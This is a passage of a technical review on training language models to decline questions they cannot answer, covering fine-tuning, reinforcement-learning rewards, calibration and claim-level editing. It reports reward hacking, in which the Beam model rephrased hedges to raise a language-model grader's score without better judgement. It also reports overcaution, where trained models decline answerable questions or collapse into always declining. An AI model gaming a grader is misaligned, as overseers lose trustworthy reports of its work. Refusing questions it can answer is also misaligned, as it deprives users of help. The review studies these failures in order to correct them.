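In Cheng and colleagues' main experiment, 45 percent of the test questions were labeled "known", meaning the model had reliably answered them before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model declined to answer about 43 percent of these, or 19.2 percent of all the test questions.

One remedy is to train on pairs of replies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better reply in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The better reply is the right answer if the model knows it and "I don't know" if the model would answer wrongly. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, which only gives the model replies to imitate, these pairs also penalise abstaining on questions the model can answer. DPO raised the share of right answers on TriviaQA from 28.6 to 39.3 percent. Answering more often was less useful on Natural Questions, where the model knew less. DPO still produced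 more right answers there, but the combined share of right answers and justified abstentions was 66.5 percent, against 69.9 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

The mix of training examples has a similar effect. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, kept the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share labelled as known. A larger share increased both right and wrong answers, so changing the mix could reduce either wrong answers or unnecessary abstentions, but not both.

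An and colleagues also tried to improve the labels. A single answer may be right by luck or wrong by a slip, so similar questions can get opposite labels. Their method, GeoDe, trains a probe to separate known from unknown questions using the model's activations, then keeps only the quarter of the training questions farthest from the probe's dividing line. Each method's score combines how well the trained model answers known questions and how well it declines unknown ones. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA.

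| Training questions | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Random selection, labelled from one answer (R-Tuning) | 75.0 |
| Only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers | 76.2 |
| The quarter farthest from the dividing line (GeoDe) | 77.6 |
| The quarter nearest the line | 73.2 |

The improvement is modest, and nearly half of it comes from the simpler rule of keeping only unanimous questions. That rule would drop the Oasis question, which has three right answers. Dropping such questions removes contradictory targets, but also the examples that could help the model learn when to answer and when to abstain. An and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion weights and acknowledge that the models still abstain too often.

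Measuring over-abstention against the original labels can mislead because fine-tuning may have erased the model's knowledge of an answer, making it right to decline. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) avoids this problem by making the model answer every question it declined in a second pass. Asking the model why it declined can't replace this second pass. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models attributed 95 to 100 percent of their abstentions on logic problems to the question, although another test showed that they could answer.

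### Recognising obscurity instead of error

A model could learn to fit the training examples without using any estimate of its own accuracy. The questions it cannot answer tend to be about obscure people and places, so declining whenever a name looks unfamiliar would match most of the labels.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this by separating two kinds of error. In the first, the model has learned almost nothing relevant, as when it gives Portland as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston. In the second, the wrong answer draws on a real association, as when the model gives Chicago, where Barack Obama lived, as his birthplace. To sort errors automatically, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. A large change meant that the answer depended on associations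 with the name.

They then trained LLaMA-3-8B to decline 1,000 questions of one kind while keeping 1,000 right answers unchanged. The table shows how often the model declined new questions.

| Questions it learned to decline | Errors without an association | Errors from an association | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors without an association | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Errors from an association | 23.5% | 33% | not stated |

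After the first kind of training, the model declined questions like the Obama one no more often than questions it had answered correctly. Training directly on such errors barely helped. The researchers think this is because the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, which it does both when it answers correctly and when it makes an association error. Monthly visits to the subject's Wikipedia page distinguished errors without an association from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, but distinguished association errors from correct answers no better than chance.

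Association errors made up 14 percent of answers about the most popular subjects and 1 percent of answers about the least popular. Users probably ask more about popular subjects, so training that mainly suppresses guesses about obscure ones may leave in place many of the errors they see.

Models can base abstention on more than a question's obscurity, since Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's abstentions followed its confidence more closely than the difficulty of the questions. But they did not study models trained this way, and following confidence would not prevent association errors. In Cheang and colleagues' tests, the answer's token probability had an AUROC of 0.49 on those errors, which is about chance. They recommend checking answers against retrieved text or another outside source, because better labels cannot add a signal that is missing from the activations.

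### New wording and new subjects

Yang and colleagues trained and tested their model with the same prompt, which told it that declining was appropriate, so their results do not show what happens without that permission. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this by including an instruction to say "I don't know" in half of the training prompts. When the researchers removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend keeping such an instruction in the system prompt, the text an operator places before every conversation. This may not be enough, since Moon's threshold-trained model lost nearly all its caution when a prompt asked for a short reply.

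How well refusal transfers to new subjects depends on how similar the questions are to the training questions. Yang and colleagues' plain-refusal model declined 48 percent of unknown questions on TriviaQA and 31 percent on a set drawn from Google searches. Their model trained to express confidence in words declined 59 and 51 percent on the same two sets. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, however, it declined only 2.6 percent of unknown questions. Guessing among four options is reasonable when errors do little harm, but the model had not learned to decline in the new format.

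Adding examples from the new subject can help a model decline questions it can't answer, but it can also make the model decline more questions it can answer. When Yang and colleagues added 284 MMLU questions to the 8,000 from TriviaQA, the model trained on one example per sample declined 79 percent of unknown MMLU questions, up from 9.5 percent. It also declined 45 percent of known ones, up from 4 percent, and its accuracy fell from 50 to 34 percent. Zhang, Diao and colleagues had more success with varied training data. After training on a mixture of five datasets, their models ranked answers on a sixth better than ordinarily fine-tuned models did.

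### Comparison with a gate

Zhang, Diao and colleagues reported that training a model on its uncertainty worked better than measuring uncertainty at test time. In all 12 comparisons, the variant that used disagreement for labelling had higher average precision than an ordinarily fine-tuned model whose answers they ranked by agreement among ten samples. But average precision also rises when a model answers more questions correctly, so it does not measure only how well the model abstains.

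Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer models and equal coverage, and got the opposite result. Averaged over three models and three datasets, 29.0 percent of R-Tuning's answers were wrong, compared with 23.6 percent for a gate that used semantic entropy on the original model. The gate did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. A gate that used a probe averaged 24.8 percent, and training the model for accuracy before adding the probe lowered that to 20.9 percent. A developer who can run a gate therefore has little reason to use the basic recipe.

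### Explicit refusal or a stated probability

Zhang, Diao and colleagues acknowledged that "sure" and "unsure" are coarse labels, and suggested that models state their confidence as a number. Yang and colleagues' results support training on finer distinctions. They asked who wrote scientific papers published in 2023, which the model could not have known. The model abstained on 34 percent of these questions when trained on plain refusals, and on 87 percent when trained to state its confidence as a percentage. They did not test whether the stated percentages were accurate, so it is unclear whether an operator could rely on them.

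Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, compared the two approaches on mathematics, using reinforcement learning for both. They trained one set of models to state a probability, with a reward based on the Brier score, and withheld answers whose probability fell below a cut-off. They trained the other set to decline directly, and those models solved more problems with fewer errors. The result may not hold for factual questions, because a model can detect that a proof or calculation is failing as it works, but usually can't detect that it is recalling a birthday incorrectly.

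An explicit refusal suits a chatbot that replies directly to users and has one acceptable level of risk, because it needs no extra software and users don't have to interpret a number. A stated probability is more useful when several applications, such as a quiz game and a reference service, share a model, because each can apply its own threshold. The operator can also recalibrate the probability on new questions without retraining the model.

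As a compromise, Cheng and colleagues trained one model on labels made with every cut-off and stated in each prompt how cautious to be. It had the highest combined share of right answers and justified abstentions on Natural Questions, at 72.3 percent, but gave fewer right answers than the model trained with a single strict cut-off.

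## Reinforcement learning with credit for declining

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This does not require the stored labels used in fine-tuning on "I don't know". Whether the model learns to decline depends mainly on how the grader scores declining.

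### What a right-or-wrong reward does

Developers who train for accuracy often give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. As on most tests, a guess then scores higher on average than "I don't know", so training replaces declining with guessing. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this on four small open models trained on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They tested the models on questions that nobody can answer, such as a maths problem with a number missing or "where are all aliens located?" Training cut refusals by more than 80 percent in some cases.

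The researchers then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave 1 point for declining those. The table shows how often each model declined unanswerable questions after each kind of training.

| Model | Maths, standard training | Maths, with 10% unanswerable | Factual, standard training | Factual, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
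| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 percentage points on a set of 40 competition problems and changed by at most 5 points on four larger sets.

This remedy mainly teaches a model to recognise faulty questions. Declining an answerable problem still earns 0, however unlikely the model is to solve it, so the reward does not encourage declining for lack of knowledge. The factual test also contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100 percent.

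### A reward with three levels

To teach a model to decline when it lacks knowledge, the grader can give a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for an error. Answering then has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right is above 50 percent. Giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error has the same effect.

Many developers apply such rewards with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares replies to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and reinforces the replies that are above the average. Suppose a model declines a question five times and answers it wrongly three times. The average reward is 2.5/8 = 0.3125, so each abstention is 0.1875 above the average and each error is 0.3125 below it. Under a right-or-wrong reward, all eight replies score 0 and the model learns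 nothing from them. The table compares the two rewards for this group and two others.

| Eight replies | Reward | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 declined, 3 wrong | Right-or-wrong | none | 0 | 0 |
| 5 declined, 3 wrong | Three-way | none | +0.1875 | −0.3125 |
| 1 right, 4 declined, 3 wrong | Right-or-wrong | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 1 right, 4 declined, 3 wrong | Three-way | +0.625 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
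| 5 right, 2 declined, 1 wrong | Right-or-wrong | +0.375 | −0.625 | −0.625 |
| 5 right, 2 declined, 1 wrong | Three-way | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

With the three-way reward, an abstention's gain in a group of eight is (wrong − right)/16. Training therefore encourages declining when wrong answers outnumber right ones and discourages it in the opposite case. Because the comparison uses the model's current answers, it changes as the model learns.

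*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this reward on two open models, training them on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and testing them on CRAG and three other sets. The paper's main result, a fall in errors from 43.5 to 19.4 percent, comes from a test with retrieved documents. The next table gives the closed-book averages over the four sets. Its last two columns are calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers.

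| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering | Points per 100 questions at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% | −38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% | −42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% | +5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% | −21.0 |
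| Llama-3.1-8B, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% | −26.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% | +10.5 |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention. The three-way reward removed most of the errors, but Qwen gave 10 fewer right answers per 100 questions than it did after accuracy training, and Llama gave about 6 fewer. At a penalty of 1, the reduction in errors outweighs this loss, though not on every test. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, both models still scored lower than they would have by always declining. Qwen also did so on Natural Questions.

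Declining also transferred better after training with the three-way reward than after fine-tuning on fixed labels. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the R-Tuning version of Llama declined 91 percent of the questions, while the version trained with the three-way reward declined 3 percent and got 85 percent right.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving full marks for declining any question that the original model had missed in all 256 attempts. With retrieval, this lowered the CRAG score from 37.2 to 32.7 points per 100 questions. They think the labels marking which questions to decline went out of date during training.

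### Models that never try declining

The three-way reward can reinforce only the replies a model already produces. If a model declines 1 percent of the time, about 92 percent of its groups of eight replies contain no abstention, so most updates give no information about declining.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company dealt with this in Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection predicts how fast a behaviour will grow during training from its share of replies, π, and its advantage under the reward. The behaviour's log-odds change in proportion to π(1 − π) times that advantage. At the same advantage, a behaviour found in 1 percent of replies therefore grows about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them.

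Reflection first fine-tuned Beam on examples from an earlier version of Beam, which had already trained on similar tasks. About two thirds of the examples were abstentions and one third were right answers. The earlier version answered each question 16 times at each of six levels of reasoning effort. Reflection took abstentions from questions where the model mostly abstained and never answered correctly, and right answers from questions where it mostly answered correctly and never answered wrongly. The examples made up less than 1 percent of the fine-tuning data.

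The reinforcement-learning questions came from web pages in Beam's pretraining data and had short, fixed answers. One asked which Texas newspaperman is credited with inventing "Two-Alarm Chili" (Wick Fowler). Filters removed questions that were ambiguous, out of date or based on a false premise. Reflection then chose questions that could teach the model something:

1. Beam answered each candidate question 16 times, and the grader scored the replies.
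2. Reflection discarded questions on which every reply earned the same reward.
3. It sorted the remaining questions into five bands by average reward and drew equally from each.
4. In the low-reward bands, it kept only questions that Beam had declined at least once.

These questions made up about 3 percent of the reinforcement-learning tasks, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Reflection notes that this reward is closely related to the three-way rewards in earlier work, Reinforced Hesitation.

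Confident errors fell during training, while accuracy stayed roughly stable on held-out questions that Beam already knew beforehand. Of the test questions that Beam declined at low reasoning effort, it answered 41 percent wrongly at high effort before reinforcement learning and 12 percent afterwards. Reflection concludes that the training changed when Beam chooses to answer and did not teach it new facts.

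### Hedges that please the grader

Reflection originally used five reward levels. From best to worst, these were a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, an abstention, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The grader, itself a language model, had to infer Beam's confidence from its wording. Beam learned to exploit this by changing its phrasing, which could raise its reward without improving its judgement.

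Reflection replaced the five levels with three and told the grader to penalise empty replies and replies with several answers. A hedged answer such as "it may be Wick Fowler" now counts as an abstention and scores 0.5 whether or not it is right. Hedging therefore has a higher expected score than a plain answer only when the chance of being right is below 50 percent. Reflection chose this rule partly to keep refusals from spreading to tasks where a tentative answer is useful.

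A model can also learn the mistakes of the grader used in training, so a test should use a different grader. Wei and colleagues checked their CRAG results with three graders, and the trained Llama's error rate ranged from 18.2 to 20.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to grade replies during training and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to grade the test.

### Collapse to always declining

Credit for declining can also teach a model to decline every question, including those it would answer correctly, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. This can happen when answering every training question would lose points on average and the same parameters control declining across questions. Early updates then make the model less likely to answer in general, even when it knows the answer.

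Recovery is difficult because the training signal shrinks as answers become rare. If a model answers a question with probability P, and an answer earns m points on average, the expected reward is P × m. The gradient, which determines how strongly training changes the log-odds of answering, is

P × (1 − P) × m

Suppose the penalty is 4 and the model would be right 90 percent of the time, so m = 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. When the model answers half the time, the gradient is 0.125. When it answers once in a thousand attempts, the gradient is about 0.0005, or 250 times smaller.

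Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the original model, but it may not prevent this. Che and colleagues show that the penalty's pull on the log-odds contains the same factor, P × (1 − P), so the reward and the penalty both stop having an effect when the model stops answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards 0, so a developer who watches only the reward may think training is going well.

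The researchers demonstrated the collapse on Qwen2.5-1.5B with questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The model's first token committed it to answering or refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly. On 500 held-out questions that the model could usually answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. In a control, the researchers removed the rewards for the hard training questions, and the median stayed at 1.000.

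A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps before the median returned to 1.0.

Che and colleagues built their training sets so that answering everything would lose points, and did not test refusals in free text. They suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse partly because answering everything may not have lost points on its training data. That explanation is uncertain, since both of Wei and colleagues' starting models gave more wrong answers than right ones on the closed-book CRAG test. The risk of collapse therefore depends on the details of training, and developers should measure coverage throughout.

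### An objective that keeps a signal for success

Arora and colleagues found the same collapse on other tasks. In one, a program in a maze could reach a goal or retreat to a safe square that was easier to reach. When the safe square earned 0.4, programs trained with standard methods learned to retreat every time. With one method, they did so at every tested reward of 0.3 or more, but almost never retreated at 0.1. On maths problems, a small Qwen3 model given a reward of 0.4 for declining learned to decline all its training questions.

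Their method, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error)

where c is the credit for declining. The logarithms make rare successes count for more. Suppose a group of eight contains one right answer, five abstentions and two errors, with c = 0.4. The software shares a weight of 0.6 among the right answers and 0.4 among all replies that are not errors. The right answer gets 0.6 + 0.4/6 = 0.667, each abstention gets 0.067 and each error gets 0.

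After subtracting the average of 0.125, the right answer gains 0.542 and each abstention loses 0.058. Under an ordinary three-way reward of 0.4, each abstention would have gained 0.025. A single success among many abstentions therefore pushes the model back towards answering. By the end of training, the small model trained this way solved 21 percent of the maths problems and declined 58 percent.

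The new objective also changes the best behaviour on questions that the model would get right with probability p, below the threshold c. The ordinary reward is highest if the model always declines such questions. Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero shows that the model should answer them a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.5, it should answer 40 percent of the time and be wrong on half of those attempts. GracefulRL thus makes training steadier, but the model answers some questions that it should decline under the ordinary reward.

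### One threshold for all stakes

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, changing the reward for declining barely changed how often TruthRL models answered. The models were trained with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for declining, 1 for a right answer and −1 for an error. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of being right was above 25, 50 and 75 percent, respectively. Averaged over three models and three closed-book datasets, the models answered 55.4, 55.8 and 55.4 percent of questions.

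In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage varied by less than 5 points. The largest change was in the wrong direction, with Llama answering 38 percent of PopQA questions when declining lost half a point and 46 percent when declining earned half a point. Wei and colleagues controlled abstention better in a test with retrieved documents, where the same three rewards led to abstention rates of 15.4, 24.0 and 33.7 percent.

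GRPO's usual scaling may explain part of this. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group contains only abstentions and errors, the division cancels the size of the gap between their rewards, so an abstention gets the same credit whether its reward is half a point or one and a half points higher than an error's. The size of the abstention reward matters only in groups that also contain right answers.

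Che and colleagues show that the scaling can also cancel a penalty that a developer sets for errors. Take a group with seven abstentions, worth 0 each, and one wrong answer, worth −L. The wrong answer's scaled result is −√7, or about −2.65, for every value of L. A lone right answer gets +2.65. Once answers are rare, training therefore gives errors and right answers equal weight. A developer who sets L at 4.5 wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above 82 percent, but in this situation training encourages it to answer whenever that chance is above 50 percent.

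Removing the division restores the penalty's size but does not ensure that the model follows a threshold stated in its prompt. In Terven and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, for example, coverage hardly changed when the stated threshold rose.

Arora and colleagues had more success by training one model on five instructions, each with its own value of c. The instruction for c = 0 was to "always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure", and the one for c = 0.8 was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On problems from AIME, a maths competition, the most cautious instruction reduced the error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 percent, while the share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

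That is a large improvement, but the model was still not cautious enough for c = 0.8. Its error rate under the boldest instruction was 79.1 percent, so it solved at most 20.9 percent there, which means the cautious model solved at most 17.8 percent. At most two thirds of the cautious model's answers were therefore right, below the 80 percent threshold. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0.8 for declining and 0 for an error, its average score was at most 0.76, while always declining would have scored 0.8.

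The instructions had a similar effect on other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model declined more often under the cautious wording. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed and unnecessary abstentions, rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. Most of the benchmark's questions are unanswerable or lack information, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model handles gaps in its own memory.

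### Rewards for stated confidence

Instead of teaching the model when to decline, a developer can have it answer every question and state its probability of being right. Software then applies a threshold. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), a method from Damani and colleagues, rewards a reply with

z − (z − q)²

where q is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the usual accuracy reward minus the squared error used in the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

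p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last form shows that the model earns the highest average reward, p², by stating q = p. Because p² rises with p, the model also gains by answering more accurately.

Without the accuracy term, a model could earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence than by answering honestly. The wrong answer would earn 0, while an honest answer with probability p of being right would earn −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.21 when p is 30 percent.

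In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models exploit such rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems and on HotpotQA questions with some of the supporting text removed, so that the model sometimes had to rely on memory. The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
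|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| RLCR with the squared error doubled | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average over thresholds | 61.1% | 19.2% | 33.1% |

RLCR kept nearly all the accuracy. Doubling the squared error greatly reduced accuracy because an honest answer then receives a reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. The model gets a higher reward by giving up on such questions, and by the end of training it sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. An operator who wants a threshold of 50 percent might accept this, but could no longer recover the withheld answers by lowering the threshold. The doubled penalty did almost no harm on BigMath, an easier set of maths problems, so testing on a single dataset can miss a flaw in the reward.

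The last row of the table is for behavioural calibration, which builds a reward from Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. The reward is calculated as if the model faced every possible threshold t and answered whenever its stated confidence q was higher. At each threshold where it answers, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). Averaged evenly over all thresholds, the reward is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. At 90 percent confidence, a right answer earns 0.9 and a wrong one loses about 1.4.

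RLCR belongs to the same family. Its reward is exactly twice the average, over all thresholds t, of a score that gives 1 − t for a right answer and subtracts t for a wrong one. The even average on Kalai and colleagues' scale gives more weight to high thresholds, so it punishes confident errors more heavily than RLCR does, and Tan and colleagues found that it tends to make models less confident. It also had lower accuracy on DeepMath, which shows that a reward can be sound in theory and still train less well.

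Models trained only for accuracy were the most overconfident, while RLCR and the even average both gave well-calibrated confidence on BigMath. In Arora and colleagues' comparison on mathematics, GracefulRL did better than the stated probabilities produced with RLCR.

Che and colleagues point out that RLCR gives little reward for improvement on hard questions. Its best expected reward is p², where p is the chance of a right answer, so raising p from 2 to 10 percent adds less than 0.01, while an accuracy reward would add 0.08. They recommend giving correctness more weight than the squared error. With double weight, the best expected reward is p + p² (plus a constant), and the same improvement adds 0.09.

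When this reward was tested on the training questions that had caused Qwen2.5-1.5B to stop answering, coverage of questions the model could usually answer rose from 47 percent to about 80 percent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. Collapse was impossible during training because the model had to answer every question. The confidence estimates came from a probe on the model's activations, so the experiment does not show that the model could state equally good estimates in words.

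### Training for accuracy before adding a gate

Zhang and colleagues train for accuracy and then add a gate, an approach that needs no reward for confidence. At equal coverage, the accuracy training lowered the gates' selective risk in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.6 percentage points on average.

The accuracy-trained models with a probe as the gate had a small average lead over TruthRL, which came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before answering. Their selective risk was 5.1 points lower than TruthRL's on Qwen3-8B, but 0.3 points higher on average on the two older models. UCPO, a method that adjusts the credit for declining during training to prevent collapse, did worse. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, 32.0 percent of its answers were wrong, against 22.6 percent for the accuracy-trained models with a probe at the same coverage.

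An operator can also add a gate to a model that has learned to decline, but the gate can only reduce coverage. When the model replies "I don't know", it produces no draft answer, so lowering the gate's threshold cannot release one.

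## Long answers with some doubtful claims

A biography or research summary contains dozens of claims, some much more certain than others. A gate that can only release or withhold the whole text handles this badly. If a biography makes 20 claims, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all 20 are correct is only 36 percent. But withholding the biography would lose, on average, 19 correct claims to avoid one wrong one.

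A model's confidence can vary even within a sentence. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* gives the example "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897". A model may have high confidence in her profession and birth year but not in the day. A system can therefore assess each claim separately and delete the doubtful ones, make them less specific or mark them as uncertain.

### Editing a paragraph claim by claim

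The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A language model splits the draft into short claims that each state one thing.
2. A confidence signal, such as agreement among samples, gives each claim a probability of being right.
3. Software compares each probability with a threshold.
4. A language model deletes or rewrites the claims below the threshold and joins the result into readable text.

Suppose a model drafts this paragraph: "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator. She was born on 24 July 1898 in Wichita, Kansas. In 1932 she flew alone across the Atlantic, taking off from Harbour Grace in Newfoundland." Earhart was in fact born in 1897 in Atchison, Kansas. The table gives invented probabilities for the five main claims.

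| Claim | Probability | True? | Less specific version | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American aviator | 0.99 | Yes | not needed | |
| Born on 24 July 1898 | 0.60 | No | Born in the late 1890s | 0.95 |
| Born in Wichita | 0.55 | No | Born in Kansas | 0.92 |
| Flew the Atlantic alone in 1932 | 0.97 | Yes | not needed | |
| Took off from Harbour Grace | 0.70 | Yes | Took off from Newfoundland | 0.93 |

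With a threshold of 0.9, deletion leaves only her profession and the 1932 flight. Making the doubtful claims less specific gives "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator, born in Kansas in the late 1890s. In 1932 she flew alone across the Atlantic, taking off from Newfoundland." This removes both errors, but also two correct details, the day and month of her birth and the name of the town she took off from.

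*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores such edits by giving each claim 1 point if it is right at full detail, 0.6 if it is right but less specific, 0 if it is omitted and −1 if it is wrong. The last column below assumes that the claims are independent.

| Action | Claims given | Wrong | Average score | Chance that every claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
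| Release unchanged | 5 | 2 | 0.2 | 22% |
| Decline the whole request | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Delete doubtful claims | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 96% |
| Make doubtful claims less specific | 5 | 0 | 0.76 | 78% |

This scoring also shows when a detailed claim is worth the risk. A detailed claim with probability p of being correct has an expected score of 2p − 1, and a less specific one with probability q has 1.6q − 1. The detailed claim has the higher expected score when p is greater than 0.8q. "Harbour Grace" has a probability of 0.70, just below 0.8 × 0.93 = 0.74, so "Newfoundland" is slightly better.

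### Deletion compared with less detail

Huang and colleagues tested these actions on GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 prompts from LongFact, a set of requests for long factual answers. "Detail kept" counts a less specific claim as 0.6 of a claim.

| Action | Claims kept | Supported by the evidence | Detail kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release unchanged | 11,705 | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
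| Release or withhold whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 62.9% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 92.5% | 0.902 |
| Make less specific, or delete | 11,085 | 98.7% | 93.8% | 0.913 |

Withholding whole answers removed about 770 unsupported claims but also about 3,570 supported ones. Deleting individual claims removed about as many unsupported claims but only about 110 supported ones. The option of stating a claim in less detail added little, because the system used it for only about 260 claims. These figures overstate how well all the methods would work on closed-book answers, because the scorer could check each claim against evidence.

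*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* tested models that had to judge their claims from memory, using their stated confidence. It measures how much information a claim carries by how far the claim narrows down the possible subjects:

information = 1 − ln(number of subjects the claim fits) / ln(number of subjects of that type)

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information score of 0.39, "born in England" 0.28, and "is a person" 0. Coverage is the share of the draft's information that remains after editing.

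Across five models, making claims less specific instead of deleting them reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of 21 percent on biographies and 13 percent on LongFact. A smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of information. Simply asking a model to remove or soften doubtful claims in its own text worked less well. At equal coverage, the share of wrong claims was 11 percentage points higher on biographies and 4.5 points higher on LongFact.

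### Conformal factuality

A threshold for each claim does not directly control the chance that the whole text is free of errors. In the Earhart example, that chance was 78 percent even though every claim was above 90 percent. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the threshold to control that chance, using the same kind of argument that conformal abstention applies to whole answers.

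People first check every claim in the answers to n sample prompts. For each answer, the method finds the lowest cutoff at and above which no false claim remains. It sorts these n cutoffs from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable chance that an edited answer contains an error. With 19 answers and an α of 20 percent, this is the 16th cutoff. If a new prompt comes from the same source, the cutoff its answer needs is equally likely to fall in any of 20 places in the order. The 16th cutoff therefore has at least an 80 percent chance of removing every false claim from that answer.

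Mohri and Hashimoto call this editing "back-off" to less specific statements. "Born in Kansas" is less specific than "born in Wichita" because it would be true of more birthplaces. Deleting a claim makes a text less specific in the same sense. The guarantee covers any kind of back-off that ends in an empty answer, but in their experiments they only deleted claims.

In one study, researchers tested GPT-4 on 50 prompts from each of three datasets, scored each claim by how often it recurred in five further samples, and removed low-scoring claims. Before filtering, about 25 to 30 percent of the biographies were free of false or unverifiable claims. Filtering raised this to about 80 percent and kept around half the claims. The edited biography of the journalist Michael Valpy lost his date of birth and his award nominations but kept his newspaper and the subjects he covered. On questions from Google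 users, filtering removed a quarter of the claims and raised accuracy by about 15 points.

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) extended back-off to rewriting single claims. Their system samples many answers to a question, starts with the most common one and gradually adds the answers closest to it in meaning. If the samples for the date of Brexit are 2020, 2019 and 2016, it starts with 2020 and adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more common than 2019. A language model then writes a claim that covers every answer in the set, and labelled questions determine how large the set must be.

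Later tests found that the filter can empty whole answers, and that its guarantee can fail when answers differ from the calibration data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, gave models reference texts, which should make the task easier. At high targets, the filter still left many answers empty, and an empty answer counts as fully factual. When the researchers set the cutoff using GPT-4's claims and applied it to another model's answers, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration data restored the target but produced many more empty answers.

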